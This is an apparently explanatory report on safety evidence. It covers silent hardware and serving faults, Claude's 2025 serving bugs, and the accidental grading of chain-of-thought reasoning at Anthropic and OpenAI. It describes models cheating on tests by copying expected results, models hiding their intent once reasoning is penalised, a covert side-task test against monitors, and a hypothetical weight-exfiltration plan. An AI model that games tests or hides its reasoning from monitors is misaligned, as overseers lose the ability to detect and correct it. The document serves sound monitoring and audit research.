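Running all of the training twice would catch most errors but double the computation, so developers repeat only part of it. Training programs already calculate some intermediate results twice to save memory. AEGIS compares the two versions and adds checksums on matrix products like those described for driver-assistance networks. The comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, and the whole system slowed training by 0.86%. AEGIS missed at least one faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that it did not cover. It also raised an alarm over a software bug that had overwritten memory, so a mismatch does not prove that the hardware is at fault.

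Xia and colleagues repeat only the query and key calculations, where errors are hardest to detect, and use checks that need less computation elsewhere. In tests with a fault in nearly every step, the final loss stayed close to normal, and the overhead was 1.65% for one model and 6.76% for another. The checks caught every error injected directly into the queries and keys. But when each fault changed only ten values, the checks missed more than half of all forward-pass faults.

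SDCHunter, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, runs after engineers notice something suspicious. It returns to the last saved weights, divides the GPUs into two groups, gives both groups the same data and compares their results. It identified all the known defective GPUs in the comparison, but that result does not account for undiscovered defects. It also caught 91% of injected faults. It fails if the fault does not recur during the replay or if both groups produce the same error.

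Replay works only if healthy GPUs give identical results, which requires a fixed order of addition, as in the robustness proofs discussed earlier. Zheng and colleagues found that enforcing this changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. Developers can also use replay to support claims about the training process. They can save the weights before randomly chosen steps, repeat those steps on other GPUs and check that the results match exactly.

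If 300 randomly chosen steps all match when replayed, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the run's steps contained an error that the replay would reveal. Showing that the share was below Google's one in 6,700 would take about 20,000 matching steps. The replay would still not reveal a mistake in the training code, because both runs would contain it.

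## Three faults in the software serving Claude in 2025

Language models reach their users through serving software, which can change a model's answers even if the model was trained and tested correctly. This software sends each request to a server, runs the model there and picks the words of the reply from the probabilities that the model calculates. In August and September 2025, three systematic faults in the serving software made Anthropic's Claude models give some users worse answers. Most of what outsiders know about these faults comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

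Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Each needs its own optimised code, and Anthropic aims for answers of the same quality on all three. The pedestrian detector's safety case depended on the claim that the computer and its code reproduce the trained model's outputs. For Claude, that claim has to hold on all three platforms and after every update.

### Misrouted requests and stray characters

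The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming feature that would let a model read a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. A routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to those servers, and the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

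Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests probably went there too. The bad answers were therefore clustered, like those from a persistent memory fault, and some users received far more of them than others. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The fault was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

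On 25 August, Anthropic introduced the second fault, a configuration error on TPU servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected three models, and Anthropic had reversed the change by 2 September.

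### The compiler fault step by step

The third fault involved XLA, the compiler that translates a model's code into instructions for TPUs. It affected how Claude chooses its next token. Claude picks at random from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99. Sorting all the tokens is slow when a model is spread over tens of chips. Anthropic therefore used a faster operation, approximate top-k, which finds the *k* most probable tokens but may make mistakes about the least probable of those *k*.

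1. Claude calculated the probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16. TPUs do some of their arithmetic faster in 32 bits, so XLA by default may convert operations to 32 bits.
2. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token were working at different precisions. When they disagreed, that token could vanish from the list of candidates.
3. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed this happening at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose the most probable token. Its engineers added a workaround for that case.
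4. In August 2025, they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision. On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), they deployed new code that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary.
5. The workaround had been hiding another fault. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, approximate top-k returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

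An invented example shows how the second step can happen. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bfloat16 can store only multiples of 1/512, so it rounds a probability of 0.4004 to about 0.40039. Suppose one operation calculates the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4004. If the next operation keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4004, it rejects the most probable token because the rounded value is about 0.00001 too low.

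Anthropic concluded that the mismatch was expected behaviour under XLA's default setting, so the mistake was in its own code, which relied on equal precision. The top-k error was a real compiler fault, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The fault was hard to reproduce because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

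Anthropic confirmed the fault only in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use. The exact operation can slightly change which tokens near the threshold stay in the list, so the repaired system does not exactly match the earlier one either.

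### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then deploys it to a small "canary" group first. It gives several reasons why these steps were not enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one wrong token may not change the final answer that a benchmark scores. The evaluations were also noisy. Each fault's symptoms differed between platforms, and the complaints looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong.

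Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model answers 80% correctly on the right server but only 40% on the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the expected score falls from 80% to 79.7%, while chance alone typically moves it by 1.3 percentage points. An engineer would need about 250,000 questions per run to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. In the worst hour the expected score would have been 73.6%. An engineer could have detected that drop with 1,000 questions, but only by running them on the production servers during that hour.

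InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who saw no sign of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. Hearn also objected that Anthropic's remedies relied on more evaluations. His criticism is fair for the compiler fault, because a unit test could compare approximate top-k directly with an exact version, without the noise of a benchmark. But a test of that operation alone could have passed, since the fault depended on the operations around it. The test would have to run inside the complete compiled model, at production batch sizes.

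Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating user reports while protecting users' privacy.

### Consequences for safety evidence

The postmortem shows that the quality of Claude's answers fell. Anthropic reports no harm, and no case in which Claude answered a request it should have refused. It also gives no refusal rates for the affected requests, so readers cannot tell whether Claude's safety behaviour changed. But for weeks, some users received answers from a system that behaved differently from the one Anthropic meant to deploy, and the usual checks, including safety evaluations, did not stop this.

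How much such a difference matters depends on the share of requests affected and the margin in the safety case. Suppose a model refuses 99.5% of harmful requests in testing and the safety case requires 99%. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the served system still meets the requirement if it refuses at least 37% of the affected harmful requests. If the fault affects 16% of requests, it must refuse at least 96.4% of the affected harmful ones. An unrelated change to load balancing can therefore make a tolerable fault unacceptable by increasing the share of requests it affects.

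There is some direct evidence that serving conditions can change refusals. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave models the same prompts in batches of different sizes, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. In three small models, automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of safety answers changed, and 0.14% of answers to ordinary questions. Of 63 apparent changes reviewed manually, only 17 were real, which puts the overall rate at about 0.16%.

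In a larger test of 15 models, answers to safety prompts changed about as often as other answers. More of the safety answers moved towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81). Kadadekar then reran 55 cases that had changed. With the standard serving software, 22 changed again. With a setting that makes results independent of batch size, none did.

These effects are small, but they come from ordinary rounding in software that works as designed. The study did not test a fault that drops the most probable token, which could have a larger effect. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact serving software and batch settings that users will get.

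### How common such faults are

Researchers have counted reported bugs in the software that compiles and runs neural networks. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified 929 bugs in five programs for running language models. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) searched two years of reports about PyTorch's compiler. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of that compiler's first stage, which translates a Python program into a graph of operations.

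| Study | Sample | Wrong output instead of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 929 bugs in programs that run language models | 122 (13%) |
| Li and colleagues | 1,582 reports of compiler bugs | 253 (16%) |
| Li and colleagues | 138 compiler reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority | 57 (41%) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 123 bugs in the compiler's first stage | 28 (23%) |

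Wrong outputs are a minority of reported bugs, but a large share of those developers consider most serious. Yuan and colleagues point out that crashes are easier to notice and report, so the true share of wrong outputs may be higher. But the first row includes garbled text, which any user would notice. Liu and colleagues also found eight cases in which a conversion tool wrote a faulty model file without warning.

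Existing tests catch only some of these bugs. Li and colleagues tried five tools for testing compilers, which together detected 33.8% of the wrong-output bugs in their benchmark. Their own tool found 23 new ones, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed. Testing the model helps little if the fault is elsewhere. *torchtest2* (2026) examined two small collections of bugs. Of the 27 silent ones, 21 were outside the scope of a tool that checks models before training. Many were in training loops, data loading or compilers.

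Some other compiler faults also appear inconsistently, as the Claude one did. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) looked for bugs that make a compiled program give a wrong answer only after certain earlier calls. It collected 135 candidate reports from four machine-learning libraries, before removing irrelevant ones.

*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models. One error lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a common benchmark by nearly 30% without any warning, and developers spent months on wrong explanations. Of the 70 resolved cases the researchers analysed, about 44% had shown up as lower benchmark scores, and about 19% came purely from numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic.

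In about half the cases, developers had looked for the cause by comparing the program with another implementation. Ekka automates this comparison by running the same prompts through the serving program and a trusted reference version, then looking for the first component where their intermediate results diverge by more than rounding would explain. It found the right cause at the first attempt in 80% of its test cases. This method resembles the comparison of trained and deployed models in aviation, except that engineers use it after something has gone wrong.

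These figures describe the mix of reported bugs. They do not measure how many requests a bug affects or how often a company deploys one, so an author cannot use them as failure rates in a formula like the one for the probability of failure on demand. A company could estimate its failure rate better from its own incident records.

### Later incidents

OpenAI investigated complaints about its programming tool Codex in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found several small causes rather than a single large one. In less than 0.25% of sessions, a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made some answers switch language mid-sentence. OpenAI also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines.

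Anthropic received another series of complaints in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in Claude Code and related products. One deliberately lowered the default amount of reasoning, which users disliked. Another told Claude to keep answers short, which turned out to lower performance on one evaluation by 3%. Only the remaining change contained a coding mistake. If a user came back after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save time. Instead it deleted reasoning at every later turn, so Claude increasingly worked without a record of why it was doing what it was doing.

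That mistake passed human and automated code review, unit tests and tests of the complete product, and lasted from 26 March to 10 April. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. The mistake did not affect the software that runs the model, so testing the model through Anthropic's API would not have revealed it.

A more recent case is unresolved. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into a possible problem with 6.1 Sol. The first notice gave no cause, so it is not evidence of a software fault.

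When a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can serve the model with software that the developer does not control. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the anomalies in benchmark scores came from wrong settings for choosing tokens. Moonshot now publishes a set of tests for providers that takes about 15 hours to run on two servers. The tests include mathematics problems with very long answers, because short benchmarks can miss errors that build up over many tokens.

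### Continuous checks of the served system

Ordinary monitoring measures whether a service is available and how fast it responds. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that a service can perform normally on both measures while its behaviour changes. Their monitor regularly sends the service a fixed set of prompts and compares the distribution of answers with earlier ones. In controlled tests, the monitor detected changes to the serving software as well as to the model.

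Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use a cheaper signal in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average these over several requests and test whether the averages have shifted by more than the usual fluctuation. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per service, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through a large marketplace reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the answers. It searches for prompts whose answers shift sharply after even a tiny change to the model.

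These methods detect lasting changes better than intermittent faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a sample of ten has only an 8% chance of including at least one of them. Tracking probabilities could also miss a fault like the one in approximate top-k if the service records the probabilities before that operation selects the tokens. A detected change may also be harmless or an improvement. For a safety case, detecting a change is mainly useful as a signal for the developer to repeat the safety evaluations on the production system.

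## Model reasoning exposed to the reward by mistake

Anthropic could fix its 2025 serving faults by changing the serving software, because the models' weights were still correct. A mistake in training code can change the weights, so correcting the code does not correct models already trained with it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed a mistake of this kind, in which their training code had passed some models' written reasoning to the programs that scored the models' work.

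### Chain of thought and reward

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal things that the answer does not. For example, a model might write a program that passes a set of tests, but admit in its chain of thought that it could not solve the problem and copied the expected results into the code. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

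Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. In each episode, the model attempts a task and the reward code gives the attempt a score, called the reward. The reward code may be an ordinary program that runs tests, or it may have another language model, called a grader, score the attempt. Training then makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and the text of low-scoring attempts less likely. That text includes the reasoning, so training always influences how a model reasons. Developers who want to read the reasoning for warning signs try only to keep the reward from depending on what the reasoning says.

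The table shows why, for a task that the model can pass only by cheating.

| Attempt | Reward if the grader sees only the answer | Reward if the grader also sees the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and says so in the reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 1 |
| Does not cheat, and fails | 0 | 0 |

The first grader rewards cheating whether or not the reasoning mentions it, so a person reading the reasoning can still discover the problem. The second rewards cheating only when the reasoning does not mention it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes this effect in real models. Penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models hid their intent instead.

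### The argument and its hidden premise

A safety argument based on reading the reasoning looks like this:

1. If the model planned something harmful that took several steps to work out, its chain of thought would usually show the plan.
2. Monitors read the chains of thought and found no such plans.
3. Therefore the model probably made no such plans.

Line 1 is more believable if training has never penalised the model for writing such plans down. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its published description of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. The argument also depends on the training code following this policy, so that no reward code receives the reasoning. This is the no-software-fault assumption applied to training, and it covers a lot of code because each training environment (a type of task with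 its tools and scoring) can have its own reward code.

If the premise is false, that is an undercutting defeater of line 1, not evidence that the model planned anything harmful.

How much this matters depends on how much a developer relies on line 1. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, recommends monitoring the reasoning alongside other safety methods and warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) called monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Monitorability is how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. Monitors can also use the actions themselves or the network's internal activations, but OpenAI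 has relied on the chain of thought as well.

### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) assesses the risk of Claude Mythos Preview taking harmful actions on its own. It discloses that a technical error in some environments gave the reward code access to the chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score text by its estimated quality. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

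Anthropic does not explain how it found the error. It does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it is plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep information out of its reasoning. In one test, models had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, so it is unclear how much of the increase, if any, came from the error.

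An earlier technical error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning to the reward. The error affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from the AI safety research group Redwood Research.

In the critique's third case, Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also reached the scoring process, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. If so, the code may have done what its programmers intended. The no-software-fault assumption would then be true, but line 1 would still be unsupported because nobody had written the requirement that the code should meet.

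### What OpenAI found

OpenAI built a system that automatically detects whether training has graded the chain of thought, and used it to scan earlier training runs. The scan showed that graders had been able to read the reasoning of several models OpenAI had since released. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

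Redwood Research had praised OpenAI, in an earlier critique of Anthropic, for apparently preventing this mistake, and noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe an intent to misbehave. The scan showed that such openness is poor evidence about whether the training code contains the mistake. A model can remain open after some accidental grading of its reasoning, or become less open without anyone noticing.

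### How OpenAI tested for damage

OpenAI's evidence that the grading did little harm came from three kinds of test.

It first compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores. If a grader gives the same scores whether or not it can read the reasoning, training cannot teach the model to write reasoning that the grader prefers.

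OpenAI also measured monitorability at different points in training. Its score, defined in *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiplies two rates:

score = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and clears 90% of good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outside researchers can now use part of the test suite, because *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the suite's datasets and the code for the score.

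In the third kind of test, OpenAI deliberately graded models' reasoning to see how much grading it takes to change what they write. Various amounts of grading did not change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

### What the tests could miss

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had raised about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect.

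Comparing the graders could detect only fairly large effects. Two graders without access to the reasoning may disagree, for example on 3% of episodes, if their instructions differ slightly. An effect on 1% of episodes would be hard to distinguish from this disagreement.

The monitorability score has a different weakness. Suppose that a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader lowered the reward in those episodes only. They would make up

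1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all episodes, or 15 in a million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while its reasoning stayed the same in every other way, so the score would not move. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

Redwood Research guesses that the whole training run may have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the affected share of 0.0015%, or 15 in a million, would be 150 million tokens. The reviewer argues that even a tiny share of such a run could exceed the training in almost all published research on the question. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a multiplication error made the share used in the comparison ten times too high, at 150 in a million. OpenAI's own experiments partly answer the argument, because they usually involved more affected samples than the training of the released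 models did. But they measured other properties of the reasoning, and rare admissions of a harmful goal may disappear at a different rate from a confident tone.

The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed signs of harmful goals or something similarly concerning. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The grading would have harmed the assessment of the model's goals before release more than the monitoring of its actions afterwards, so a safety case that uses the chain of thought for both should treat them separately.

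All of this evidence about OpenAI's models comes from OpenAI. Redwood Research found it reasonable for readers who trust the company to report fairly, but not convincing for those who assume it would select favourable results.

### How much Anthropic's argument depended on the reasoning

Redwood Research mainly criticises Anthropic's processes. Redwood argues that after the first technical error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed how it develops models so that reasoning could not be exposed to the reward again. It warns that similar mistakes could be fatal with more powerful models, and that they become more likely as companies hand more of the development work to AI. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that errors in its training and other processes did not pose significant safety risks this time, but showed a standard of rigour too low for more capable models.

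In the same critique, Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on being able to monitor the reasoning. Redwood therefore does not treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, and thinks the company takes more care over evidence more central to its safety plan.

The risk report supports this reading. Anthropic says that monitoring a model's reasoning is not, in general, a reliable way to detect an attempt to do harm. It claims only that if the reasoning text does not visibly discuss a topic, the model is probably not working through that topic in many successive steps. Part of the evidence for this claim is an experiment in which researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so the useful content was in the ordinary meaning of the words, not in a hidden code.

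As with hardware faults in training, this test of the finished model already includes any effect the error had on mathematical reasoning. The error is a bigger problem for an argument that assumes "we did not train on the reasoning", because it makes that assumption false.

The risk report does use the model's reasoning as evidence in places. In a section on whether Mythos Preview could copy its own weights out of the company, Anthropic argues that such a complicated plan would probably have to be obvious in the model's reasoning, where monitoring could catch it. Anthropic rates this protection as weak, so losing it would change the overall assessment only slightly. The same mistake would do more damage to a safety case that relies heavily on the chain of thought.

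### Other causes and later models

Correct reward code alone would not make line 1 true. Training that scores only answers can still change the reasoning, because habits learned in writing answers carry over to it. The OpenAI review calls it very plausible that this carryover affected monitorability more than the accidental grading did, and warns against concentrating too much on the grading.

Recent measurements also suggest that the general decline in monitorability is a bigger problem than these errors. OpenAI found that better base models and some changes in network design help models solve problems without written reasoning, and it expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models.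 On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

A grading error can also affect later models. Developers often begin training a new model on text from older ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the new model can inherit reasoning habits that the error produced. A safety case that relies on the new model's reasoning therefore needs the no-software-fault assumption to hold for the older models' training too.

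Further training may repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The stage improved monitorability in all three models tested, each of which researchers had deliberately made less monitorable. Because the stage deliberately rewards the reasoning, a developer who used it could no longer claim that training had left the reasoning alone, and would have to rely on measurements of the resulting monitorability.

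### Random audits

The simplest check is to read what the reward code actually receives. Redwood Research suggests auditing 100 random samples of its exact input. If a share *p* of episodes exposes the reasoning, the chance that the audit includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰

| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
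| 8%, as in Mythos Preview | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5%, as in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error | 1% | 29,956 |

An audit of this size would almost certainly have included an example of the 8% error but missed the earlier one.

An auditor can review an affected episode and still miss the problem if nobody has told them that the reward should not have access to the model's reasoning. This may happen at a company whose policy was unclear. Before the first large training run, developers may also lack a representative sample of episodes to audit.

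Purely random sampling is an inefficient way to find this kind of fault, because a mistake in one environment's reward code usually affects many of that environment's episodes and none in other environments. If a training run uses 2,000 environments, reading one episode from each would reveal any environment that always exposes the reasoning, however rarely training uses it. That would take a fifteenth as much reading as 30,000 random episodes. Auditors can also take extra samples from the end of training, where Redwood Research thinks even a very small error could affect behaviour.

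### Altering only the reasoning

A program can check far more episodes than a person can read. Redwood Research proposes a test that works as follows:

1. Choose a stored episode at random.
2. Change the reasoning, but leave the task, the actions and the answer as they were.
3. Run the reward code on the original and on the altered version.
4. Compare the two rewards.

If the reward code never receives the reasoning, changing only the reasoning cannot affect the reward. So if the code always gives the same score to the same input, a single difference in reward proves that it received the reasoning.

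A grader may give different scores to the same attempt, so the test has to distinguish real differences from this variation. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and typically vary by one point. An 80% chance of detecting an average shift of one point, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 16 scorings of each version. A shift of a tenth of a point requires nearly 1,600. Developers can pool scorings across many episodes, but very small effects still take many scorings to detect.

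The test should also include replacement text that a grader would be likely to penalise, such as a statement that the answer is a guess. If the test replaces one harmless passage with another, a grader that lowers the score only when the reasoning contains an admission of cheating will give both the same score.

Developers can avoid the noise by checking the grader's input instead of its score. They can insert a random string into the reasoning and search for it in everything the reward code receives. This finds direct copying even if the grader ignores the reasoning, but it can miss a summary that leaves the string out. Developers can detect such a summary by altering the reasoning, provided the summary affects the score.

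A safer design would remove the reasoning in one shared piece of code before any environment's reward code runs. Developers could then thoroughly verify one small program, though a mistake in it could expose the reasoning in every environment at once. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours. A process that caught most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, and could have protected Mythos Preview.
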